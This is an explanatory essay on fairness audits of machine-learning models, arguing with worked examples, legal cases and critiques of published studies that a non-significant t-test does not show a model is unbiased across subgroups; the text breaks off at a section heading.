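# Does a non-significant one-sample t-test show that a model is unbiased across subgroups?

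## What the test does and how an audit uses it

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model checks whether the model works as well for some groups of people as for others. The auditor runs the model on a test set of cases with known answers and computes an overall score, such as accuracy or error rate, on the whole set. The auditor then computes a subgroup score, which is the same measure for one group, such as women or patients over 70. The two scores almost never match exactly, because chance affects the score on any small set of cases, so the auditor needs a way to distinguish chance variation from a real difference. One common tool is the one-sample t-test, which checks whether the mean of one set of numbers differs from a fixed reference value. When the test shows no statistically significant difference, auditors often report that the model is unbiased.

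A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) might get 1,700 of 2,000 test cases right, an overall score of 85%. If it gets 30 of the 40 cases from one subgroup right, that subgroup's score is 75%, and the observed gap is ten percentage points to the subgroup's disadvantage. The auditor wants to know the true gap, the one that would appear if the classifier ran on everybody in the population the test cases came from.

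### The calculation

1. Write down a 1 for each of the 40 cases that the classifier got right and a 0 for each that it got wrong. The mean of these numbers is 30/40 = 0.75.
2. Find the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual numbers scatter around their mean. Thirty of them lie 0.25 above it and ten lie 0.75 below. The squared distances add up to 7.5; dividing by 39 (one less than the number of cases) and taking the square root gives 0.439.
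3. Divide by the square root of 40 to get the standard error, 0.069. This is roughly how much the subgroup score would vary from one random sample of 40 people to the next.
4. Express the observed gap in standard errors: t = (0.75 − 0.85) / 0.069 = −1.44.
5. Look up how often a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, turns up by chance. The right reference curve is the t-distribution with 39 "degrees of freedom", again one less than the number of cases, and the answer is about 0.16.

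The null hypothesis, the claim the test may reject, is that the subgroup's true accuracy is exactly 85%, so the true gap is zero. The p-value of 0.16 is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as those observed, if that hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. If the classifier were right 85% of the time for this subgroup, about 16 in every 100 samples of 40 would give results at least this extreme.

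The auditor chooses a significance level, nearly always 5%, before looking at the data and rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is below it. The classifier misclassified 25% of the subgroup's cases, compared with 15% of cases overall. Since the p-value of 0.16 is above 0.05, the auditor records "no significant difference", which can easily lead to the conclusion that the model is not biased against this group. Does the test justify disregarding the difference in error rates?

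### Two kinds of error, and the range of plausible gaps

The test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or type I error, occurs when the true gap is zero but the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The significance level is the false alarm rate the test is designed to have, so at 5%, about one in twenty tests will give a false alarm when the true gap is zero. A miss, or type II error, occurs when there is a true gap but the auditor fails to reject the null hypothesis. The miss rate depends on how large the gap is, how many cases the subgroup has and how much the scores vary.

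Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a stated size when that gap exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. With 40 cases and a true gap of ten points, this test's power is well below 50%.

A confidence interval gives the same information in a more useful form. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated sampling, captures the true value 95% of the time. In the example, the interval extends 2.02 standard errors to either side of the observed gap (2.02 is the cut-off for 39 degrees of freedom), from about 24 points worse than the overall score to 4 points better. It includes zero, which is equivalent to the test not rejecting, but it also includes shortfalls of 15 and 20 points.

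The t-test is an approximation when every number is a 0 or a 1. For rates in small groups, Wang (2026), in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, recommends a more stable formula, the Wilson interval. It puts the subgroup's accuracy between about 60% and 86%, so the gap could be anywhere from 25 points worse to 1 point better, which hardly changes the practical conclusion. Wang gives a similar example in which a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in another, and the interval for the difference runs from 26 points lower to 6 points higher for the first group. She advises collecting more evidence, avoiding confident claims in either direction, and considering whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

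### Why failing to reject does not confirm

This kind of test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Suppose the auditor had used the same data to test the hypothesis that the classifier is right only 65% of the time for this subgroup, a gap of 20 points. Then t = (0.75 − 0.65) / 0.069 = +1.44, and the p-value is again about 0.16. The 40 cases fit a 20-point gap exactly as well as they fit no gap, so an auditor who treated non-rejection as proof would have to accept both hypotheses.

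Medical statisticians met this problem long before fairness auditors did. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note in the *British Medical Journal*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its p-value was above 5%. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to find evidence of one. Their example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trialists had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they wanted to detect was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

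Altman and Bland also describe a case where mistaking non-significance for no effect long delayed recognition of a treatment's value. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached significance, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) presents six principles from the American Statistical Association (ASA) and notes that nothing in them is new. Four apply directly to the audit. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, so 0.16 does not mean a 16% chance that the classifier treats the subgroup equally. A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. If the subgroup's accuracy were still 75% but it had 400 cases, t would be −4.6 and the p-value far below 0.001, although the observed gap would still be ten points. The ASA also warns against basing a decision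 only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. If the classifier had got 28 of the 40 cases right instead of 30, the p-value would have been just under 0.05, and the result would have changed from "no significant difference" to "significant difference". Finally, a high p-value does not in itself count as support for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better.

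The ASA left error types and power out of its statement to keep it short, though they are much of what an auditor needs to judge a non-significant result. Wasserstein and Lazar single out a companion article that covers power, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), by Greenland, Senn and colleagues.

The test is still useful for establishing that a gap exists. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) recommends the usual no-difference test for external audits because a rejection would mean that the model is unfair. But a developer who hopes to report no gap has an incentive to include fewer people from the subgroup in the test set, since that makes a non-significant result more likely.

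### What goes into the test

"We ran a one-sample t-test" can describe at least three different analyses, and they do not support the same conclusions.

The worked example tests one subgroup's cases against the overall score. Each data point is one person's result, so the sample size is the number of people. The calculation treats the overall score of 85% as a known constant, but it is an estimate from a test set that includes the 40 people in the subgroup. Some auditors avoid this problem by comparing each subgroup with everyone outside it, as in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026).

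Another analysis tests **a list of subgroup scores against the overall score**. Each data point is one group's score, so the sample size is the number of groups. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024) did this in *FAIIR* for a tool that reads text conversations between young people and Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service, and suggests which of 19 issues each one concerns. They scored the tool by F1, which combines precision (the share of its suggestions that are right) and recall (the share of the right issues it finds). The overall F1 was 0.64. Scores for the demographic subgroups ranged from 0.59, for 32 conversations with trans female users, to 0.69, for 46 conversations in an "unspecified" ethnicity category. The smallest group, First Nations users, had ten conversations and the largest had 5,955, but a test on the list gives every group equal weight.

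Obadinma and colleagues describe the tool's predictions as unbiased across demographic subgroups in a heading, and report below it that a one-sample t-test "(p-value < 0.001)" found no significant difference from overall performance. This is confusing as printed, because a p-value below 0.001 ordinarily means a significant difference. The 28 rounded F1 scores in their table have a mean of 0.644 and a standard deviation of 0.020. Testing them against 0.64 gives t = 1.13 and a p-value of about 0.27, which is consistent with their finding of no significant difference but not with the p-value they printed. Either way, the test concerns the average of the 28 group scores, so it doesn't show how the tool performs for trans female users or any other single group.

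The remaining analysis tests **prediction errors against zero**. It applies when a model predicts a quantity, such as a symptom score. The auditor subtracts the true value from each prediction and tests whether the mean error is zero, without using the overall score. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of bias in how language models handle requests that would shift power, uses a similar test. It gives each model a signed bias score and tests the mean across 24 models. It also tests the absolute values of the scores to detect bias in either direction, because positive and negative scores can cancel in a mean.

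Researchers can also use a comparison with zero as a shortcut for labelling scores. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like cognitive biases in language models, scores bias from −1 to 1 and labels any score between −0.088 and 0.088 "neutral" because it is not significantly different from zero. The band is this narrow only because the calculation assumes two groups of 1,000 values each. With 40 values in each group, the same formula would give a band of about ±0.44, and a score of 0.4 would count as neutral.

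Researchers who use related tests differ a good deal in how much they claim. *Using AI to measure Parkinson's disease severity at home* reports a mean error of 0.60 points for 267 male subjects and 0.55 for 222 female subjects. A two-sample t-test, which compares the means of two groups directly, found no significant difference (p = 0.21). *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data*, which concerns recordings for remote Parkinson's assessment, had much smaller groups. In one speech analysis, the model made errors on 7 of 44 recordings from one sex and 13 of 57 from the other. This difference was also not significant, and the researchers describe their subgroup results as preliminary, not as definitive evidence of fairness. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* is similarly cautious, reporting "little evidence of systematic demographic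 bias" and calling for larger samples.

Public accounts of an audit can also overstate its results. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre whose researchers helped build FAIIR, claimed in *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025) that the tool's consistent scores ensure "equitable support for diverse youth populations", which no test of F1 scores could establish.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

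Part of the trouble is that "bias" has more than one meaning. In statistics, it is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value, as defined in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022). A method can be unbiased in this sense even if every estimate is wrong, as long as the errors average to zero. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) also distinguish systematic distortion from random error in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They add that this statistical view does not cover the full range of risks from bias in AI systems, and they also discuss the concerns of American discrimination law, such as treating someone less favourably because of race or sex.

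In a fairness audit, "bias" usually refers to a difference between groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) uses an international technical standard's definition of bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call "biased" an overloaded term and prefer to speak of performance disparities. They show that many common summaries of those disparities are themselves biased in the statistical sense, because on average they exaggerate how much a model's performance varies between groups.

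A model can be statistically unbiased and still serve one group worse than others, and a statistically biased model can treat all groups alike. Suppose a model predicts pain on a scale from 0 to 100. For one group it is ten points too high half the time and ten points too low the other half, while for everyone else it is never more than two points out. The first group's mean error is zero, so the predictions for that group are statistically unbiased and a test of the errors against zero has no difference to detect. A clinician relying on the predictions would still serve that group worse. Conversely, a model that overstates everybody's pain by five points is statistically biased but has no gap between groups.

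There are three main views of what an auditor should conclude about fairness from the 40-person subgroup's p-value of 0.16. The first is that an auditor who tests for a difference and detects none may clear the model, at least until better evidence arrives. The second is that the auditor should give no verdict and instead publish the estimated gap with its uncertainty, here ten points worse with a range from 24 worse to 4 better. The third and most demanding view puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model is fair. They must state beforehand how large a gap would be negligible and then show, typically with an equivalence test, that the true gap is smaller.

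## The case for clearing a model when no significant difference is found

An auditor who cleared the classifier in the worked example could defend the decision on practical grounds, because small groups often show gaps by chance. If the classifier's true accuracy for the 40-person subgroup were exactly 85%, about half of all random samples of 40 would still show accuracy at least five points above or below that. About one sample in 15 would show accuracy at least ten points below it. An auditor who treated every observed gap as bias would find bias in practically every model, including the fair ones, so the audit would not help anyone decide which models to worry about.

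False alarms also do harm. A hospital might withdraw a tool that helps its patients, including those in the subgroup. A developer might lower the score at which the model flags patients from that group to correct a gap that doesn't exist, and so create a real difference in treatment. Testing at the 5% level puts a known limit on how often false alarms occur.

Another argument is that whoever alleges bias should carry the burden of proof. No finite test set can show that a gap is exactly zero, so an auditor who demanded proof of perfect equality could never approve any model.

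### The two-standard-deviation rule

US courts have reasoned similarly about discrimination since the 1970s. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a convicted man argued that officials in Hidalgo County, Texas, had kept Mexican Americans off grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, so random selection would have put about 688 of them among the 870 people summoned over 11 years, but the actual number was 339. The Supreme Court calculated a standard deviation of about 12 for random selection, so the shortfall was roughly 29 standard deviations. It added in a footnote that, with samples this large, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of just under 5%.

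The Court used the same method a few months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. If the relevant pool of teachers included the city, it was 15.4% Black, and the expected number of Black hires was about 62, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. Without the city, the pool was 5.7% Black, and the expected number was about 23, less than two standard deviations above the actual number. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which pool was right, and said that it did not mean to require precise calculations of statistical significance.

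For the classifier, the method gives an expected 34 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2.26. The classifier gave 30, which is 1.8 standard deviations lower, so a plaintiff who relied on this shortfall alone would probably struggle.

But *Hazelwood* also shows that a result below the threshold can establish little. Even measured against the smaller pool, the district had hired about a third fewer Black teachers than expected. A court that finds the statistics too weak decides only that the plaintiff has not proved the case, not that the employer treats everyone alike. Similarly, a non-significant test does not justify an auditor's writing that a model is "unbiased".

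The legal burden also depends on the accuser being able to get the evidence. Partida could use the county's own records, which covered 11 years. In an internal audit, the developer usually chooses the test set, and the people who might allege bias have no say in how many people from their group it includes. The burden-of-proof argument is therefore much more convincing when an outside auditor has plenty of data than when a developer tests its own model on 40 people.

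The law has been changing, mostly in favour of defendants. *Castaneda* was a constitutional case about jury selection, but its arithmetic spread to employment law, where a policy has a "disparate impact" if it disproportionately harms a group, intentionally or not. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the usual order of proof under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. The plaintiff shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity, the employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

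In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact liability are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office thinks the law should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would presume that hiring practices such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would require plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that in July the department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination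 is intentional.

These steps mean that federal agencies now expect a plaintiff to show more than a significant gap. They do not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and a Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts. The plaintiff's heavier burden is also no reason to believe that a non-significant gap is zero.

### Acting as if there were no gap

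Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory behind modern hypothesis tests, offered a justification that doesn't depend on who bears the burden of proof. In a 1933 paper, they looked for rules of behaviour that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run, rather than trying to decide whether any single hypothesis is true. An auditor who "accepts" the null hypothesis under such a rule need not believe it. The auditor acts as though it were true, perhaps by approving the model, and relies on the rule to limit errors over many audits.

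That record depends on the miss rate as well as the false alarm rate. Suppose an auditor tests 200 models, 100 with no gap for some subgroup and 100 with a ten-point gap. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the auditor would pass 95 of the models with no gap and 20 of those with one, so about one in six approved models would have the gap. For the 40-person subgroup, the power to detect a ten-point gap is only about 28%. The auditor would then pass 95 models with no gap and 72 with one, so 43% of approved models would have the gap, not much better than the 50% expected from approving models at random.

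The same calculation works for a single audit. The likelihood ratio of a non-significant result is the probability of getting that result if the gap exists, divided by the probability of getting it if there is no gap:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − α)

Here α is the significance level. Multiplying the prior odds that the gap exists by this ratio gives the odds after a non-significant test. The table starts from even odds between a gap of the stated size and no gap, with α at 5%.

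| Power to detect the gap | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the gap after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 28% (the 40-person subgroup, ten-point gap) | 0.76 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

The case for clearing a model is strongest when the test has high power. A non-significant result is good evidence against a gap if the test had 90% power to detect it, but almost no evidence if it had 10%. With 400 people in the subgroup instead of 40, the test would have over 99% power to detect a ten-point gap, and a non-significant result would bring the probability of such a gap below 1%. An auditor could then reasonably act as if there were no gap that large. But the test would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point gap, so the same result would be weak evidence against a gap of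 that size.

Clearing a model on a non-significant test is also more reasonable when there was little reason to suspect a problem. If earlier studies made a gap of the stated size 80% likely, a non-significant result at 90% power would still leave a probability of about 30%. If the gap was only 20% likely before the test, the same result would lower the probability to below 3%.

The table also assumes that the auditor knows only the verdict, "not significant". In practice the auditor also knows the count, which can support the opposite conclusion. The probability of getting exactly 30 of 40 cases right is about 14% if the classifier's true accuracy for the subgroup is 75%, and about 4% if it is 85%. The result is therefore nearly four times as likely under a ten-point gap as under no gap. An auditor who began with even odds between the two would now put the probability of a ten-point gap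 at 79%, not the 43% implied by the verdict alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for a gap, because a ten-point gap is the one that fits these data best. But the result is also nearly three times as likely under a five-point gap as under no gap. An auditor who knows only the verdict would become slightly less worried about the classifier, when the count should make them more worried.

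### The inference in published audits

Three medical studies draw the same inference using methods other than the t-test. They compare groups by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 15,685 people from a US health survey and tested it on about 1.29 million from a telephone survey. The AUROC was 0.723 for men and 0.712 for women. They report a p-value of 0.142 and conclude that the model performs comparably for both sexes.

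The p-value of 0.142 does not fit the rest of their results. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.721 to 0.725 for men and 0.710 to 0.714 for women, which don't overlap. The difference is therefore about 7.6 standard errors from zero, so the p-value should be far below 0.001. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, but correcting for a handful of comparisons could not raise it to 0.142. In the same table, a slightly larger difference of 0.014 between two age groups has a p-value of 0.031, although those groups are smaller.

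"Comparable" might still be a fair description, because a difference of 0.011 is small and many clinicians would probably ignore it. That judgment depends on the size of the gap, not on the p-value. Pall and colleagues also did not clear the model as a whole. They found an AUROC of only 0.607 for people aged 60 and over, against 0.742 for the youngest adults, and called this severe bias. They could not fully examine race and ethnicity because 44.2% of those entries were missing from the telephone survey.

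*An Algorithm to Classify Real-World Ambulatory Status From a Wearable Device* (Popham, Burq and colleagues, 2023) relied on overlapping confidence intervals. The algorithm uses a smartwatch's motion sensor to tell whether the wearer is walking. In a pilot study of 75 employees of the watch's maker, half of them held out for testing, the intervals for men and women did not overlap, which suggested a difference. In a larger and more diverse study, the intervals overlapped, and the paper reported "no meaningful performance difference" by age, gender or race.

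Defenders of the clearing view worry about gaps that appear in a few dozen people and vanish in a larger sample, and this may be a good example. Popham and colleagues also considered statistical power, keeping half of their participants for testing partly so that they could compare subgroups. However, besides being smaller, the pilot took its correct answers from an ankle-worn step counter, while participants in the larger study labelled their own activity. Random mistakes in those labels would pull every group's AUROC towards 0.5 and make a real gap look smaller.

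Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is also a weak test. Suppose two groups' scores each have a standard error of one point and differ by three points. Their 95% intervals overlap, since each extends almost two points to either side, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03. When the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only once the p-value falls to about 0.006. An auditor who clears a model whenever intervals overlap will therefore miss more real gaps than one who tests the difference directly at the 5% level. The intervals can also be wide. For white men aged 31 to 65, the algorithm's AUROC was 0.817, with an interval from 0.750 to 0.867. The researchers note that this was not significantly different from 0.834 for the whole cohort, but the interval includes values as much as 0.08 below that.

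Ramsis, Fascetti and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a digital biomarker for peripheral artery disease*, come closest to the worked example because they compared each subgroup with the whole cohort. Their model uses the signal from a light sensor on the toe to detect narrowed leg arteries. They used 5,237 recordings from 2,362 patients, and the best version had an AUROC of 0.848. For each subgroup, they drew 1,000 random resamples of its data, recomputed the AUROC each time, and compared the results with those from the same procedure on the full cohort. Every p-value was above 0.05, and they call the model "highly generalizable" in the abstract.

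Only 126 of the patients were Black, of whom 51 had the disease by the study's definition and 75 did not. If the model's AUROC in that group were 0.85, Hanley and McNeil's standard formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way. Having several recordings per patient would narrow the interval somewhat, but a true shortfall of five points could easily go undetected. There was also a specific reason to suspect a gap, because melanin absorbs some of the light that the sensor relies on. The researchers did not measure skin tone. Ramsis and colleagues acknowledge both points in their discussion and say that the small number of Black patients may limit how far the results generalize, but the abstract does not include this caution.

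### A fairness score that counts only significant gaps

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) builds the inference into a formula. The paper tests language models on two hospital decisions: whether an emergency patient needs immediate care, and whether an inpatient should get opioid painkillers. Each case appears in 13 versions, one with no demographic details and 12 that differ only in the patient's stated race and gender. Five measures then compare the model's answers across versions, for example by checking whether the average prediction shifts or whether predictions become more erratic for some groups.

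For three of the five measures, the calculation begins with an omnibus test, a single test for any difference among all the groups. If it is not significant, the model gets a fairness score of 1.0, which means perfectly fair. If it is significant, further tests compare particular groups, and the score is one minus the unfairness:

unfairness = (1 / number of comparisons) × sum of (I × effect size)

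I equals 1 if a comparison is significant and 0 if it is not. The other two measures omit the omnibus test but use the same rule, so the framework always treats a non-significant gap as no gap, whatever its size.

A smaller test set can therefore make the same model look fairer. One measure is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distributions of predictions, which ranges from 0 to 1. At a 5% significance level with a Bonferroni correction for 12 groups, the distance is significant above about 0.08 for the 1,020 emergency test cases, but only above about 0.15 for the 273 opioid cases. A distance of 0.12 would lower a model's score on the emergency task but leave it at a perfect 1.0 on the opioid task.

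The design has an advantage over the medical studies. Because the versions of a case are identical apart from race and gender, a test that compares them case by case can detect very small shifts, so a non-significant result is fairly informative. The test for average predictions works this way, and the four models scored between 0.27 and 0.77 on it across the two tasks. The tests for variance and for the overall distribution lose this advantage because they treat the versions as if they came from separate groups of patients. All four models scored 1.00 for variance on both tasks, and seven of the eight distribution scores were also 1.00. Adappanavar and colleagues interpret the variance scores as evidence that the models are highly stable. They may be, but the tests would also have missed small differences. The tests do detect large differences, since some of these scores fell below 0.4 when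 the researchers cut the prompts down to the patient's age and main complaint.

### A t-test on random subsets

*A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees* (Yan, 2025) builds models that predict how well small AI systems will perform, so that researchers don't have to run an experiment on each one. Some of its mathematical guarantees hold only if these predictions are unbiased in the statistical sense, meaning that their errors average zero. To check this, Yan runs a one-sample t-test of the errors against zero on the whole dataset, then repeats it on 30 randomly chosen subsets.

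Yan writes that the tests may refute an assumption but cannot confirm it, and his results illustrate why. He repeated most of his experiments 30 times and recorded how often the p-value was at least 0.05, which should happen about 95% of the time if the predictions are unbiased. One of his models, a linear one that predicted errors in forecasts of calculus students' grades, passed only 43% of the tests on the whole dataset but 85% of the tests on subsets. The subsets came from the same data, so the predictions had not become less biased. Each subset had fewer cases, so the test detected the bias less often. In a stock-trading experiment, which he ran only five times, the predictions failed the whole-dataset test every time, and Yan accepted that one of his guarantees did not apply there.

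His tables label these tests "GroupBias", but they use random subsets, not demographic subgroups. A random subset has, on average, the same mix of people as the whole dataset, and so the same expected score. In the worked example, a random 40 of the 2,000 test cases would include, on average, fewer than one member of the 40-person subgroup. The classifier could get all of that subgroup's cases wrong, and a typical random subset would look no worse than the full test set. If a model overestimated women's pain by ten points and underestimated men's by ten, the errors in random subsets with equal numbers of each would average about zero. An auditor has to sort the cases by the relevant characteristic to find either problem.

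That leaves the audit of Kids Help Phone's conversation-labelling tool as the only clear example to hand of a one-sample t-test on a list of demographic subgroup scores, and one example can't show how common the test is. Studies that draw the same inference are easier to find. The diabetes, smartwatch and artery studies each used a different procedure, but all three took the lack of a detected difference as a sign that the model works about equally well for the groups they compared.

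## The case for reporting the size of the gap and its uncertainty

An auditor can also report the estimated gap and its confidence interval without calling the classifier biased or unbiased. In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) make this case for models that predict how students will do. They argue that no useful educational algorithm is entirely free of bias, so auditors should estimate how much worse a model works and for which students.

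They object just as strongly to estimates given without a measure of uncertainty. One study they discuss called a model "somewhat" better for Hispanic and Latino students because its AUROC was 0.81 for them and 0.80 for white students, even though only 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic or Latino.

### What a p-value mixes together

Rearranging the formula for the t-test gives:

t = (gap / standard deviation) × √n

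The t-statistic is the average gap divided by the sample standard deviation, multiplied by √n, where n is the number of people the auditor tested in the subgroup. The ratio depends on how the model performs, while √n depends only on the sample size. The p-value reflects the product of the two, so a reader who sees only the p-value can't tell a large gap in a small group from a small gap in a large one.

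Suppose another subgroup has 40,000 people and the classifier's accuracy for them is 84.5%. The gap is half a percentage point, t is −2.76 and the p-value is about 0.006. The ten-point gap in the 40-person subgroup had a p-value of 0.16. An auditor who reports only significance would flag the half-point gap but not the ten-point one.

The intervals give a more sensible picture. For the large subgroup, the gap is between 0.1 and 0.9 points, which few people would consider a reason to withdraw a model. For the small subgroup, the classifier could be much worse or slightly better, and more data are needed to tell which.

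### Ways to express the size of a gap

Statisticians call the size of a difference an effect size, and the choice of measure can change how serious a gap looks. The table compares the worked example with a model that makes rare errors, such as failing to warn about a dangerous drug interaction.

| Measure | 15% errors overall, 25% in the subgroup | 0.1% errors overall, 0.4% in the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
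| Difference in error rates | 10 points | 0.3 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.67 | 4 |
| Ratio of accuracy rates | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| Cohen's h | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The raw difference is the easiest to interpret because it converts directly into numbers of people. A difference of 10 percentage points means ten more errors for every 100 members of the subgroup. When errors are rare, though, the raw difference can make a serious disparity look trivial. An error rate of 0.4% rather than 0.1% is a difference of only 0.3 points, but it makes members of the subgroup four times as likely to suffer the error, and it means 3,000 more people affected if a million of them use the model.

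The ratio of error rates shows that disparity but not how rare the errors are. It is also very unstable. If the auditor had tested 1,000 people from each of two groups and found four errors in one group and one in the other, the ratio would be 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 36. One more error in the better-served group would halve the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts errors or correct results, since the ratio of accuracy rates in the same data is very close to 1.

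Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares two proportions after a transformation:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Proportions near 50% vary more by chance than those near 0% or 100%. The transformation corrects for this, so gaps with the same h are about equally easy to detect at any base rate. Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But these labels don't account for harm, and an h of 0.06 is well below "small" even when the error is a missed drug interaction.

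For ratings and other numerical scores, the usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. It lets an auditor compare gaps on different scales, but it doesn't show how a gap is distributed within a group. A d of 0.1 could mean that a model rates everyone in a group a tenth of a standard deviation too low, or that it rates one person in ten a full standard deviation too low and everyone else correctly. Wang warns that the extreme values in fairness data often belong to the people with the worst outcomes, and suggests reporting a high percentile, such as the 90th or 95th, alongside a typical value.

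Low base rates also leave fewer positive cases to learn from. If only 10% of the 40-person subgroup have a disease, the auditor has just four cases for estimating how often the model misses it. Choi and colleagues simulated models that worked equally well for everyone, with an AUROC of 0.6, and compared a group of ten people with a group of 990. When 40% of each group were positive cases, the middle 90% of the observed AUROC gaps ranged from −0.23 to 0.29. When only 10% were positive, which left one positive case in the small group, they ranged from −0.56 to 0.40.

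### The thresholds in use

Auditors who report effect sizes often compare them with a fixed threshold. The best known is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, which the EEOC now proposes to rescind. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

In Wang's example, a system selects 12 of 40 people from one group and 80 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule. One more selection from the smaller group would raise the ratio to 0.81, which passes. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.45 to 1.24, so the data are consistent with both a severe disparity and a modest advantage for the smaller group. The guidelines partly account for this uncertainty by letting agencies disregard a difference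 that fails the rule if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or act on one that passes if it is both statistically and practically significant.

The rule also allows larger gaps when base rates are high. If an employer hires ten of 1,000 applicants from one group and seven of 1,000 from another, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer fails, although three more hires would close the gap. If it hires 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes, although the second group's applicants are five times as likely to be rejected. An auditor who applied the rule to accuracy would pass the classifier in the worked example, which has a ratio of 0.88.

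Automated essay scoring has its own threshold. Testing companies compare a machine's scores with human scores of the same essays, using a version of Cohen's d called the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / pooled standard deviation

In a 2012 framework that the industry still uses, Williamson, Xi and Breyer limit the SMD to 0.15 in either direction for all essays together and to 0.10 for each subgroup. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes the 0.15 limit as widely used. The subgroup SMD is often the only fairness check that researchers run or report, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024).

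The SMD is an average, so it can miss errors that cancel out. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with an SMD of 0.01 on which the machine's scores predicted the human ratings poorly, reducing the mean squared error by only 25% compared with giving every response the average score.

The 0.10 limit is also hard to apply to small groups. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, trained a scoring model on American school essays and tested it on 10,402 others. The overall SMD was close to zero, but he reports −0.59 for 914 essays by English learners and −0.43 for 73 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students. These values are surprisingly large for a model that exactly matched the human score on 67% of all essays, so they are worth checking against the raw scores. Ormerod cautions that SMDs can be unreliable for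 smaller groups.

For a model this accurate, the differences between machine and human scores have a standard deviation about half that of the scores. The 95% interval for a group of 73 essays would then extend about 0.12 on either side of the SMD, which is more than the limit. Even if the model had no gap, the SMD for a group of that size would exceed the limit about one time in ten, and for a group of 40 more than one time in five. The auditor could still clearly detect a gap of −0.43, but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.05 from one of 0.15.

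Some researchers judge the size of a gap without a formal threshold. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), a comparison of language models as essay graders, describes differences of up to 5% in scoring error by race or age as relatively mild in their legal, practical and policy implications. That judgment may be right for practice essays but wrong for a university entrance exam. A threshold makes auditors consistent, but they still have to decide how much a gap matters in a particular use.

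### Intervals for small groups

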